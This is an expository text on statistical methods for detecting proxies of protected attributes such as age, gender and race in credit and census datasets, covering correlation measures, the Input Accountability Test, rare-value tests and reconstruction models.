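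The result also depends on where the cuts fall. For the nine invented borrowers, the correlation ratio between age and housing is 0.71. Splitting them at 35 gives a V of 0.58, and splitting them at 25 gives 0.50. With three groups (under 35, 35 to 45, and over 45), V is 0.47. An algorithm can choose the cuts instead of the analyst, but it places them according to how the ages are distributed, and lenders or laws may treat people differently at other ages. V on age groups is most useful when a rule already defines the groups, for example by protecting people above a certain age. Otherwise the correlation ratio loses less information.

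Grau and colleagues found more bias against age than gender in German Credit, while the earlier studies had found the opposite. They attribute the reversal to the automatic grouping, and warn that a malicious decision-maker could pick whichever method justifies a biased decision. The difference from the earlier study that used the mixed matrix may also come from squaring. Most of the links between age and the other columns had entered that matrix as squares, which made them smaller, and using V removed that reduction. Grau and colleagues also changed the starting values of the simulation, so their comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

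### Several protected attributes at once

A regression can include all the protected attributes together. Suppose a lender regresses income on age and gender for 1,000 people, among whom men tend to be older (the correlation between age and being a man is 0.30). Age alone explains 6% of the variance in income, gender alone explains 2%, and together they explain 6.5%. The joint F-test of both coefficients gives $(0.065/2)/(0.935/997)$, or about 35, well above the threshold of 3.0, so income is clearly related to the protected attributes.

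To test gender alone after accounting for age, the analyst compares the regression with gender to the one without it:

$$F = \frac{(R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{age}})/q}{(1-R^2_{\text{both}})/(n-k)}$$

Here $q$ is the number of added coefficients and $k$ is now the number of coefficients in the larger regression, including the constant. With $q = 1$ and $k = 3$, F is 5.3 and the threshold is about 3.9. Gender still adds explanatory power, but only 0.5% of the variance in income, a quarter of the 2% it explains on its own. The rest overlaps with age. A lender who wants to know why incomes differ would look at the 0.5%, but someone guessing gender from income can use the full 2%, because the guess works equally well whether or not the link comes through age.

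### The Input Accountability Test

Income is related to gender and age, but a lender also has a good reason to use it. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a regression test that accounts for such reasons, the Input Accountability Test. They derive it from American employment law, particularly *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison argued that guards need strength and that size indicates it. The Court accepted strength as a job requirement but rejected height and weight as measures of it, since they could exclude women who were strong enough.

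The test has three steps:

1. Name the target, the quality on which the decision may legitimately depend, such as strength for a guard or creditworthiness for a borrower.
2. Regress the column on the target, using past records that contain both, and keep the residuals. For height, the residuals are the part of each person's height that strength does not explain.
3. Regress the residuals on the protected attribute and test whether the coefficient is zero.

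If the coefficient differs significantly from zero, the firm must leave the column out of the model. Otherwise the column can stay, even if using it disadvantages one group.

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate the idea with twelve invented applicants for a job that requires a strength of 60. The six men have strengths of 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 and 40, and the six women have 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Every man meets the height requirement and no woman does. The height requirement therefore excludes two women who are strong enough and admits two men who are too weak.

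A linear regression is enough to show the steps, although Bartlett and colleagues recommend a logistic one for yes/no columns. Each extra point of strength raises the predicted chance of meeting the height requirement by 1.15 percentage points. The men are 33.3 points stronger on average, so strength accounts for 38 percentage points of the 100-point gap between men and women. The other 62 remain in the residuals. The F-test in the last step gives 16.1, which is above the threshold of 4.96, so height fails.

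They contrast this with a muscle-mass exam that four men and two women pass. Four men and two women are also strong enough, but they aren't all the same people. For each sex, the exam rejects one person who is strong enough and accepts one who isn't. These errors balance out, and the exam satisfies the test even though twice as many men as women pass.

### Objections to the test

Luo (2023), in *Detecting Training Data Biases*, an undergraduate thesis, proposes replacing the two regressions with one, which predicts the column from the target, the protected attribute and all the other columns together. Luo points out that the coefficients differ between the two procedures. The size of the difference is easy to derive if one leaves out the other columns. If $\beta$ is the gap between the groups at equal strength, the two-step test estimates

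$$\beta\,(1 - R^2_{zT})$$

where $R^2_{zT}$ is the share of the variance in gender that the target explains. For the twelve applicants, the single regression gives a gap of 100 points, since every man meets the height requirement and no woman does, whatever their strength. Strength explains 38% of the variance in gender, so the two-step test reports 62 points. The two-step version therefore understates the gap most when the groups differ strongly in the target.

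Adding the other columns, as Luo does, correctly clears a column whose link with gender comes entirely through another column. But if a table contains two near-copies of the same proxy, such as height in centimetres and trouser length, each will explain most of the other's link with gender, so both could pass even though either one reveals gender.

The second step also gives the analyst some freedom, because Bartlett and colleagues present it for a straight-line relationship but allow other shapes. Luo warns that someone could add the square, cube and higher powers of the target until almost nothing remains in the residuals, at which point virtually any column would pass.

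Large samples cause the opposite problem. When Bartlett and colleagues simulated two million employees with an unbiased muscle-mass exam, strength did not explain a gap of 0.13 percentage points between women's and men's chances of passing. Random measurement error caused this gap, but it was statistically significant, so the exam would have failed the test. They suggest also calculating the probability that a randomly chosen woman fares worse than a randomly chosen man, which was about 50% here. In their simulation of 800 employees with a height requirement, the unexplained gap between women and men was 35 percentage points.

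The target is a more serious weakness because firms rarely observe it directly. If managers record women's strength as lower than it is, the second-step regression counts part of an unfair height gap as a difference in strength, and height passes the test more easily. The health-care algorithm that used past spending to measure need, which Bartlett and colleagues also cite, had a flawed target of this kind.

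Random errors in the target can make a fair column fail. Suppose male employees have an average strength of 68 and female employees 62, and the prison considers an exam that measures strength perfectly. Random errors make up a fifth of the variance in its existing strength records. A regression on these records accounts for only four fifths of the six-point gap, so women's residuals are still 1.2 points lower on average than men's. With 800 employees and a realistic spread of strengths, this gap would be significant and the perfect exam would fail. Lenders face the same problem, since whether someone repaid one loan is a very noisy measure of creditworthiness.

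The test is also hard to pass for columns that predict the target weakly. If all columns are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between the residuals and the protected attribute is

$$r_{xz} - r_{xT}\,r_{zT}$$

where $x$ is the column, $z$ the protected attribute and $T$ the target. The second term is the part of the association that the target accounts for. Housing in German Credit has a correlation ratio of 0.30 with age. For the target to account for a link that strong, its correlations with the column and with age would have to be about 0.55 each, and a yes/no repayment record is unlikely to reach that with either. Most columns that encode age would probably fail.

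A lender might then have few columns left. Yang and Dobbie argue, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, that excluding race and everything correlated with it is unlikely to work in practice, because nearly all inputs are correlated with race. They prefer to keep the columns and remove the influence of race with statistical adjustments. Bartlett and colleagues reply that these adjustments need the protected attribute in the model. Scoring people differently by gender would be unlawful, and giving everyone the average value of gender introduces errors that can fall on qualified members of the protected group. Bartlett and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy and expect a strict rule to push firms towards columns that measure the target more directly, just as the Court wanted the prison to test strength directly.

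Gillis doubts that inspecting inputs can make machine-learning credit pricing fair, and warns that excluding many inputs could leave people without conventional credit records unable to borrow. Gillis would instead have regulators test the prices an algorithm produces for different groups.

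## Where these measures fail: curved, skewed, rare and local relationships

Pearson's correlation, Cramér's V and R-squared each reduce the relationship between two columns to one number, and the usual significance tests rely on further assumptions about the data. When an assumption fails, the number, its p-value or both can be misleading. A lender can fix a misleading p-value by using a different test on the same number, but a misleading number requires a different measure.

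### Curved relationships

Pearson's $r$ measures only straight-line association. Suppose the ages in a table are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and another column holds the squared difference between each person's age and 50. This column falls with age until 50 and then rises symmetrically, so $r$ is exactly 0. Yet the column narrows anyone's age to at most two values. A value of 900, for example, means the person is 20 or 80. Spearman's correlation is also 0, because ranks only help when a relationship keeps the same direction throughout.

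An answer of 0 is right if past scores took off one point for each year of age. A model with only this column could not reproduce any of that penalty, because the average age is 50 at every value of the column. The answer changes if past scores penalised only people over 65, who make up a quarter of the table. Half of the people with values above 225 are over 65 and the rest are under 35, while nobody with a lower value is over 65. The column therefore explains a third of the variance in a yes/no indicator for being over 65, and a flexible model would reproduce a third of the penalty. A linear model would reproduce 23%, since the column's Pearson correlation with that indicator is 0.48. So a lender should test the age groups that its rules or the law single out, as well as age in years.

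Another remedy is to cut age into bands and regress the other column on them. With six ten-year bands, R-squared is 0.86. The direction matters, because regressing age on bands of the other column gives an R-squared of 0.

### Distance correlation and mutual information

Two measures can detect curved relationships without anyone guessing the shape beforehand. The recipe for distance correlation, which *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) describes as simple enough to explain in an elevator, starts with pairs of people:

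1. Compute the difference in age between every two people and put the results in a square table. Do the same for the other column.
2. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages from every entry and adding back the overall average, so that every row and column averages zero.
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two centred tables and average the products.

If $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the centred entries for persons $i$ and $j$, this average is the squared distance covariance, and dividing by the columns' own values puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

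$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{dCor}(x,y) = \frac{\mathrm{dCov}(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}(x,x)\,\mathrm{dCov}(y,y)}}$$

The squared distance from age 50 has a distance correlation of 0.49 with age. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) showed that the population value of this measure is zero only if the two columns are independent. Columns with a curved relationship, by contrast, can have a Pearson correlation of zero. In the simulations of *Brownian distance covariance* (2010), a test using this measure was more likely to detect relationships that change direction than were tests that assume a particular distribution or use ranks.

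Distance correlation is harder to act on than R-squared. A value of 0.49 isn't a share of variance, so a lender can't use it to calculate how much of a penalty would return through proxies. Its sample value is also above zero for unrelated columns, and with many rows even a trivial value becomes statistically significant. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in metric spaces via distance correlations* (2024) proposes testing whether the measure exceeds a threshold chosen in advance rather than zero. Computing the measure directly from its definition also requires comparing about 1.2 billion pairs of people for a table the size of Adult.

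Mutual information measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another. If $p(x,z)$ is the share of rows with value $x$ in one column and $z$ in the other, and $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are the separate shares,

$$I = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

The measure sums terms that each compare how often two values occur together with how often they would if the columns were unrelated. It ignores the order of values and the distance between them, so it suits nominal columns and relationships of any shape. For numeric columns, the analyst has to choose bands or another way of estimating these frequencies.

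Dividing mutual information by its maximum makes values comparable across protected attributes. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, computed mutual information for Adult and described it as running from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two columns are interchangeable. Their highest value was 0.271, for sex and relationship. Their numbers match the formula with natural logarithms, and on that scale the maximum for sex in Adult is about 0.64, the uncertainty in sex. Relationship therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, so reading 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1 greatly understates the link. Their 0.094 for race and native country is about 17% of its maximum of 0.55.

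Chance inflates mutual information, as it does Cramér's V. For two unrelated columns with $k$ and $m$ categories, the average mutual information in a sample of $n$ rows is about $(k-1)(m-1)/(2n)$. With 41 countries and five racial groups in 1,000 rows, that is 0.08, nearly as high as the value for race and native country in the full Adult dataset. With Adult's 48,842 rows, the chance value is below 0.002, so the association there is real.

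### Skewed columns and outliers

Loan amounts and capital gains have long tails, in which a few people have values many times larger than everyone else's. Pearson's $r$ multiplies deviations from the average, so these few people can determine the result. Suppose ten borrowers are aged 20, 25 and so on up to 65. The youngest borrowed 10,000 and each older person borrowed 1,000 less than the one before, except the 65-year-old, who borrowed 100,000. The correlation between age and loan amount is −1 among the first nine borrowers and +0.45 among all ten.

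Spearman's correlation for the same ten people is −0.45. The large loan ranks only one step above the next largest, so it can't outweigh the other nine. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* also suggests Spearman's correlation when numeric columns contain outliers. Spearman's correlation suits the altered loan amounts in German Credit too, because it gives the same result as it would on the original Deutschmark amounts.

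Ranking discards information too. Most people in Adult have no capital gain, so they all share one rank, and Spearman's correlation mostly compares people who have a gain with people who don't. If very large gains revealed something about age, Spearman's correlation would barely reflect it.

Looking for outliers in each column separately can miss odd combinations. An age of 22 and an employment length of 30 years are each ordinary, but a borrower record with both is almost certainly a data error. *Skipped* correlations identify outliers from both columns together and leave them out. *Inferences About the Skipped Correlation Coefficient* recommends them because many other robust correlations don't account for the overall structure of the data.

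The p-value can be wrong even without a striking outlier. *Testing the significance of a correlation with nonnormal data* (2012) reports that when data don't follow a bell curve, the usual test for $r$ can produce too many false alarms and miss real associations. It compared 12 methods in simulations, and transforming the data first gave the fewest errors of both kinds for most sample sizes of 20 or more. One such transformation replaces each value with its rank, then replaces the rank with the value a bell curve would have at that rank. *Normrank Correlations for Testing Associations and for Use in Latent Variable Models* (Wright, 2024) found this more powerful than both Pearson's and Spearman's procedures for some shapes of distribution. For strongly skewed data, a nominal 95% confidence interval for $r$ can also miss the true correlation far more than 5% of the time, and adding rows doesn't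 always help.

### Groups that vary by different amounts

The joint F-test assumes that a numeric column varies equally within every category. It pools all the rows to estimate a single variance, and the largest category dominates that estimate. If a small category varies more than the rest, the test underestimates how much that category's average can vary by chance.

Suppose a table has 950 employed borrowers, whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, and 50 unemployed borrowers, whose ages have a standard deviation of 20. Both groups have the same average age in the wider population. The gap between the two sample averages has a standard error of about 2.8 years, mostly from the unemployed group. The F-test estimates this standard error as 1.6 years, so it treats any gap above about 3 years as significant. Gaps that large occur by chance in about 28% of samples, instead of the intended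 5%.

If the larger group varies more, the F-test is instead too conservative. It produces almost no false alarms, but it detects only gaps above 5.6 years, although a gap of 3 years would be enough.

Welch's test estimates the variance of each category separately. For two groups with averages $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$, variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, its statistic is

$$F = \frac{(\bar y_1 - \bar y_2)^2}{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}$$

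*Wd∗-test* explains that with more categories, each one gets a weight of $n_j/s_j^2$, so a small category with a wide spread has little influence. In the example, the unemployed group's weight relative to the employed group is a quarter of what it would be based on size alone.

The ordinary test is prone to false alarms when groups differ in both spread and size. *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide for skewed measurements, reports 2,000 simulated experiments for each setting. The ordinary test did reasonably well with equal sample sizes even when the spreads differed, but Welch's version controlled false alarms much better when both differed. Categories in lenders' tables are rarely equal in size. Checking the variances first is not a reliable way to choose between the tests, because a sample doesn't always show whether the population variances differ, as Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009)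 point out in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*. Delacre (2020) argues that psychology researchers pay too little attention to the ordinary test's assumptions, which are often unrealistic in that field. Using Welch's test every time has little downside and avoids the choice. Switching to ranks doesn't solve the problem, because the Kruskal-Wallis test that FairLens uses is also unreliable for comparing typical values when the groups' spreads differ.

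R-squared still describes the table correctly when variances are unequal, but it can miss information in the difference between them. In the earlier example of working hours, women and men had equal averages but very different spreads. Neither the F-test nor Welch's test would detect a difference, even though hours revealed gender perfectly. A lender can find such a relationship by cutting the numeric column into bands and computing Cramér's V, which would be 1 in this example if the cuts fell at 30 and 40 hours.

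### Small counts

The chi-squared approximation used to calculate the p-value for Cramér's V is unreliable when expected counts are small. Suppose a table has 500 women and 500 men, and all five people with a certain loan purpose are women. The expected counts for that purpose are 2.5 women and 2.5 men. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

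Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value by counting the possible outcomes instead of approximating it. If loan purpose were unrelated to gender, the chance that five people drawn from the table are all women would be about 0.031. Five men would be equally likely, so the p-value is 0.062, a borderline result that the approximation made look significant.

*Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) describes rules for related statistics that are looser than the usual minimum expected count of five, some allowing a count as low as 0.5. It suggests merging categories until the table meets the rule, though merging can hide a revealing category inside a larger one. Fisher's test has no minimum, but the calculation becomes unmanageable for large tables.

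A permutation test works for large tables and for almost any measure. The analyst shuffles the gender column, which breaks any link with the other columns, and recomputes the measure. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is one plus the number of shuffled results at least as strong as the original, all divided by 1,000.

For very small tables, one can calculate an exact p-value by listing every arrangement. In the FairLens example with two men and two women, there are six ways to assign the women to the four rows, and two of these separate the genders perfectly, with the women's scores either both highest or both lowest. The exact p-value is 1/3, not the 0.12 that the library's test gives, so four rows could not provide good evidence of a link.

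Small counts also distort V. Bergsma's correction adjusts for the part that chance adds. *Improving the accuracy of estimating indexes in contingency tables using Bayesian estimators* (2021) instead replaced the raw share of rows in each cell with a Bayesian estimate. In simulations with one to ten rows per cell, this reduced the bias and overall error of a generalised version of Cramér's coefficient in many cases, and helped most when rows were scarcest.

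Small counts can still give strong evidence. In Adult, all 23 people born in Laos are in the racial category "Asian-Pac-Islander", which makes up 3.1% of the table. If country and race were unrelated, the chance of this would be less than one in $10^{34}$, although Weerts and colleagues raise statistical significance as a concern because there are only 23 rows. The share among people from Laos in general is less certain, with a 95% lower bound of 88%. Both calculations assume that the 23 rows are independent, which they may not be.

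### Rows that belong together

The Adult dataset comes from a survey of whole households, so some of the 23 people may be relatives. If they came from eight households, each of a single race, the lower bound would drop from 88% to 69%. Lending data has the same problem when one customer appears in several rows. The strength of an association may hardly change, but its p-value is too small because the test assumes the rows are independent.

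Statisticians correct for this with a design effect. If the clusters have an average of $m$ rows, and $\rho$ is the correlation between rows in the same cluster, the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of rows by it gives the number of independent rows that would be equally informative. Suppose 2,000 customers have five loans each, and each of two columns has the same value in all five of a customer's rows. Then $\rho$ is 1, the design effect is 5, and the 10,000 rows are only as informative as 2,000 independent ones. A correlation of 0.03 is highly significant with 10,000 independent rows ($t = 3.0$) but not significant with 2,000 ($t = 1.3$).

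Long clusters matter even when their rows are only slightly alike. *GEMCo* (2026), which compares collections of counselling conversations, measured correlations of only 0.031 to 0.040 between passages of the same conversation. With 50 passages per conversation, a correlation of 0.04 would give a design effect of nearly 3. *GEMCo* multiplies the standard error by the design effect, whereas the usual formula multiplies the variance, so *GEMCo*'s intervals are wider than they need to be. A lender can avoid estimating $\rho$ by keeping one row per customer, or by shuffling whole customers in a permutation test.

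### Many tests and small effects

The Bonferroni correction keeps false alarms rare across a screen, but Weerts and colleagues warn that the number of tests increases exponentially when the lender also checks subgroups and combinations of columns. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* uses the term "proxy fishing" for an auditor's freedom to try many measures, columns and populations until something looks like a proxy. For example, a link between a column and a protected attribute could be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

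The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged columns, not the chance of getting any. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that, and so on, then flags every column up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With the 36 scores for German Credit, the limit is 0.0014 for the smallest p-value and 0.014 for the tenth smallest. A lender with enough rows can also search for proxies in one half of the table and test only the candidates it finds on the other half.

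Corrected p-values still don't measure the strength of a relationship. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026), which checks online experiments for unbalanced groups, flags an imbalance only when the Bonferroni-corrected p-value is significant and V is above 0.01. A flag leads to an investigation instead of automatic rejection. The same two conditions would suit a proxy screen, but with a higher minimum V.

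Some researchers lower the minimum V for columns with many categories. *GEMCo* divides Cohen's benchmarks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for small, medium and large effects by $\sqrt{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of categories. With 66 categories, a V of 0.06 counts as large. That is risky for a small table, because an unrelated column with 66 categories would typically have a V of about 0.25 in 1,000 rows. The chance value falls to 0.06 only at about 17,000 rows. For a protected attribute with two groups, $V^2$ is the share of a penalty that returns, however many categories the column has, so there is little reason to change the minimum.

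### Rare values

A single cutoff for V can also miss a value that completely reveals gender. Suppose half the people in a table are women, and 1% of everyone has a certain code, all of them women. V between having the code and gender is only 0.10. It can't be higher for a code this rare, because the 99% of people without the code are almost evenly split between women and men.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, derive this ceiling for tables with two rows and two columns. If a share $a$ of people have the value, a larger share $b$ belong to the group, and everyone with the value is in the group, then

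$$V_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}}$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.5$, this gives 0.10. V can reach 1 only if the value and the group are equally common.

Pohle and colleagues' main example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died, compared with 19 of the 158 unvaccinated. The death rates were 1% and 12%, but V is only 0.23, which looks weak. Given the shares of patients who were vaccinated and who died, V could be at most 0.28. Pohle and colleagues recommend measures that reach 1 whenever the dependence is as strong as those shares allow. One is Cole's coefficient, $C$, which is the covariance divided by the largest covariance possible with those shares, and it is 0.83 here. Another is Yule's $Q$, which is $(OR-1)/(OR+1)$ and equals 0.86 here. The odds ratio $OR$ is the odds of recovery for vaccinated patients divided by the odds for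 unvaccinated ones.

For a rare value that is more common inside the group than outside it, $C$ has a simple form:

$$C = \frac{\text{group's share among people with the value} - \text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}}$$

In Adult, 242 people work in private household service, and 94% of them are women, compared with 33% of people in the whole table. V is 0.09, close to its ceiling of 0.10, and $C$ is 0.91.

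Under the formula for returning penalties, the 1% code would restore only 0.1 points of the average gap from a 10-point gender penalty, so its low $V$ correctly reflects its small effect on the average. But the few women with the code would still receive the full penalty. $C$ shows this risk but not how many people it affects. It is 1 for the code and nearly 1 for "Wife" in Adult, which covers 14% of the women. It is also 1 for a value that only one woman has, so it needs a confidence interval. Even with 357 smallpox patients, the 90% interval for $C$ runs from 0.44 to 0.96.

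The ceiling is a bigger problem for Tschuprow's T, another measure for contingency tables. According to the documentation for the R statistical software, T reaches 1 only if each column fully determines the other. A column with ten categories that determined gender perfectly would have a T of only 0.58, even though a lender doesn't need to know whether gender also determines the column.

### Simulated pockets and rare values

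Sharma tested how well common measures detect such cases, using simulated tables of 10,000 records in which the group makes up 20%. Two of the five simulated columns had no relation to the group. The other three did:

- In the smooth ramp, the group's share rises steadily with the column's value.
- In the local pocket, the group is concentrated in a tenth of the records, just below the middle of the column's range.
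- The rare value is a yes/no column in which 1% of the records have a "yes", and most of those belong to the group.

Sharma varied the strength of each link. At the strongest setting, the values in the pocket are 100 times as common inside the group as outside it, as is the rare value, and in either case 96% of the people who have them are group members. The last column of the table gives the largest observed share of group members in any tenth of the records or, for the yes/no column, at either value.

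| Simulated column | Pearson's $r$ | AUC | Distance correlation | Mutual information | Cramér's V | Largest group share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Local pocket | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Rare value | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Pearson's $r$ misses the pocket completely, even though the pocket holds nearly half of the group. Distance correlation is sensitive to any dependence in theory, but its value of 0.17 would be easy to dismiss. It is low because most distances between people have nothing to do with the narrow band where the group is concentrated. Mutual information does better on the pocket. The uncertainty about membership in a group that makes up 20% of the table is 0.50 nats, and the pocket removes 29% of it, while the rare value removes only 3%.

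Sharma concludes that all the aggregate measures have trouble with local and rare proxies. For the pocket, that understates how well Cramér's V does, since 0.61 is a strong association and exceeds the limit of 0.5 that ehrapy uses. The AUC of 0.52 is low partly because Sharma ranked people by the column's value. A decision tree that isolates the pocket would reach an AUC of about 0.74. The rare value is the strongest evidence against relying on a single measure, because even a good classifier can identify only the 5% of the group who have the value, and so can't do much better than 0.52.

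### Testing the most revealing region

Sharma's alternative is to look for the region of a column where the group's share is highest. For a nominal column, each category is a region. For a numeric column, the analyst divides the records into regions of equal size, such as tenths. The column counts as a proxy if

$$\max_R P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T$$

where $Z=1$ means that a person belongs to the group and $X \in R$ means that the column's value lies in region $R$.

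A fixed threshold $T$ would treat groups unequally. To require a share of 95% is to require values 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group is half of the table, but 614 times as common if it is 3%. This ratio is a Bayes factor, the number by which seeing the value multiplies the odds of membership. Sharma fixes the Bayes factor $B$ and calculates the threshold from it and the base rate $\pi$:

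$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B = 19$, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the table, 83% for one that makes up a fifth, and 37% for one that makes up 3%. The 1% code passes easily because everyone with it is a woman.

In Adult, the largest-share test flags "Husband" for men, and "Wife" and private household service for women. It also flags several countries of birth for Asian-Pacific Islanders, including the Philippines, China and India. For this group, mutual information ranks "born in the United States" above all of those countries, because US birth is evidence *against* membership. The largest-share test separates evidence for membership from evidence against it and shows which values reveal membership.

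Sharma's test also misses links that V catches. Marital status has a V of 0.46 with sex, but no marital status passes the test's threshold for either sex. Among people married to a civilian spouse, 89% are men, but men make up 67% of the table, so the Bayes factor is only 3.8. A lender that used only Sharma's test would leave this column in the model without further review, and one that used only V would miss private household service.

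The test has to cover majority groups too. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, so every gay person is recorded as never married. If 5% of people are gay and 30% of straight people have never married, only 15% of never-married people are gay. The Bayes factor is 3.3, which doesn't pass the threshold. Testing for straight people does reveal the link, because everyone who has ever married is straight.

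Small regions can reveal small pockets, but they also produce high shares by chance. In a table of 1,000 people where a group unrelated to the column makes up 20%, the highest share among ten regions of 100 people would typically be about 26%, while among 100 regions of ten people it would typically be 50% or 60%. Fixed boundaries can also split a pocket between two neighbouring regions, which dilutes it in both. Sliding the region along the column avoids this but creates about as many overlapping regions as there are records.

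To account for noise, Sharma compares the threshold with the lower end of an interval for each region's share, and in the Adult dataset leaves out values with fewer than 30 records. Private household service narrowly passes the 90.4% threshold, with a lower bound of 91.3%. Each interval applies to a single region, so screening many regions still requires a correction for multiple testing.

Choosing a cutoff for the Bayes factor is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a limit on V. Sharma uses 19 for Adult and 3 for a newer census table, where having no high-school diploma becomes a proxy for the category "some other race alone". With a cutoff of 3, being married would have been a proxy for being a man in Adult. For small groups, guesses based on a proxy can be mostly wrong even when the Bayes factor is large. The test flags birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the category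 "Other", although only 20% of people born there belong to it.

American lenders seldom know their applicants' race and often estimate it from names and addresses, which can distort the measured share of each group. In Sharma's example, an estimator gives every group member a 0.9 probability of belonging to the group and everyone else 0.1, so a region where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have a share of 86%. Sharma lowers the threshold to match, assuming that the estimator's errors don't depend on the column under test. This assumption fails for ZIP codes because the estimate of race already uses the address.

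The design of the simulations favours the proposed test. Sharma set the strength of each link using the group's share in the most revealing region, which is the quantity the test estimates, so its steady response across all three shapes is unsurprising. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods. The Adult results are easier to trust, because anyone can recount the rows. Like V, the test examines only one column at a time, as Sharma acknowledges.

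## Predicting the protected attribute from many columns at once

Suppose a gym chain has two branches, East and West. East admits women in the morning and men in the evening, and West does the opposite. A lender's table includes which branch each customer uses and at what time of day, taken from card payments.

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| East | 100 women | 100 men |
| West | 100 men | 100 women |

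In a dataset of 400 customers, half the customers at each branch are women, as are half the morning customers and half the evening ones. Pearson's correlation, Cramér's V, mutual information and distance correlation are therefore all zero between gender and branch, and between gender and time of day. Yet branch and time of day together determine every customer's gender.

A linear regression of gender on both columns also has an R-squared of zero. A decision tree could fully reproduce an old gender penalty with only two levels of splits, first on branch and then on time.

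Weerts and colleagues call such a set of columns a complex proxy. Their example is a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone reveals little about sex once the school has many female graduates, but anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man. The lender could combine the two columns and screen the result, but only if someone thinks of combining them. Eighteen columns form 153 pairs and 816 triples, and a triple can determine gender even if none of its pairs reveals anything. Location data are even harder to screen, because precise coordinates can place a person in a men's or women's bathroom.

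### The reconstruction test

The lender can instead train a model to find the combinations:

1. Remove the protected attribute from the inputs, along with every other column that the lending model won't use. Age can help to predict gender, for example, so keeping it would overstate what a model without age could infer.
2. Set aside some of the rows, say a fifth, keeping all of one customer's rows on the same side.
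3. Train a model on the other rows to predict the protected attribute.
4. Score its predictions on the rows set aside, and compare the score with what guessing from the base rate would achieve.
5. Remove columns, retrain the model and see how far the score falls.

Scoring on separate rows is essential because a flexible model can memorise the rows it learns from, for example by their customer numbers.

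Weerts and colleagues recommend testing with the same type of model that makes the decisions, so that the test can find whatever relationships that model could use. For the gym customers, logistic regression would do no better than chance. Even a decision tree can fail, because it usually chooses one cut at a time and may stop before the second cut when the first brings no improvement. It is therefore safer to try several types of model.

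Removing one column at a time can mislead about how informative each column is. Removing either gym column reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, although neither is informative alone. If a table records height in both centimetres and inches, removing one of the two columns doesn't change accuracy, although each is informative. The lender should therefore also train models on single columns and remove related columns together, much as the health-records study added columns in batches.

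### Accuracy, balanced error rate and AUC

The counts that Weerts and colleagues give for Adult are enough to score a very simple reconstruction, which predicts sex from "relationship" alone.

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Not-in-family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own-child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Other-relative | 689 | 817 |

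The most accurate rule picks the more common sex in each category, so it predicts "woman" only for "Wife" and "Unmarried". It is right 77.2% of the time, about ten points better than always predicting "man". But it misclassifies 61% of the women and only 4% of the men, because accuracy gives the larger group more weight.

The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates:

$$\mathrm{BER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{share of women classed as men} + \text{share of men classed as women}\bigr)$$

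Always guessing "man" gives a balanced error of 0.5, as does a coin toss, whatever the share of men in the data. The most accurate rule for predicting gender from "relationship" has a balanced error of 0.33. Guessing "man" only for husbands lowers it to 0.20, since this misclassifies one woman and 40% of the men, but the rule is less accurate, at 73.5%.

Both scores depend on the cutoff the model uses to choose between the two guesses. The AUC doesn't, because it depends only on how the model ranks people. The "relationship" column alone gives an AUC of 0.86 for gender in Adult. Ceccon and colleagues' classifier, which also used the other columns, reached 0.93, so "relationship" supplies most of the signal.

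To find the share of an old penalty that would return, the lender needs the R-squared of the predicted probabilities on the held-out rows rather than any of these scores. It equals $1 - \text{MSE}/(p(1-p))$, where MSE is the mean squared error of those probabilities and $p$ is the share of women.

### Scores for other tables

Protected attributes are easier to predict in Adult than in some other datasets. The AUC was 0.79 for age in German Credit and at most 0.65 for gender in the Taiwanese credit card records.

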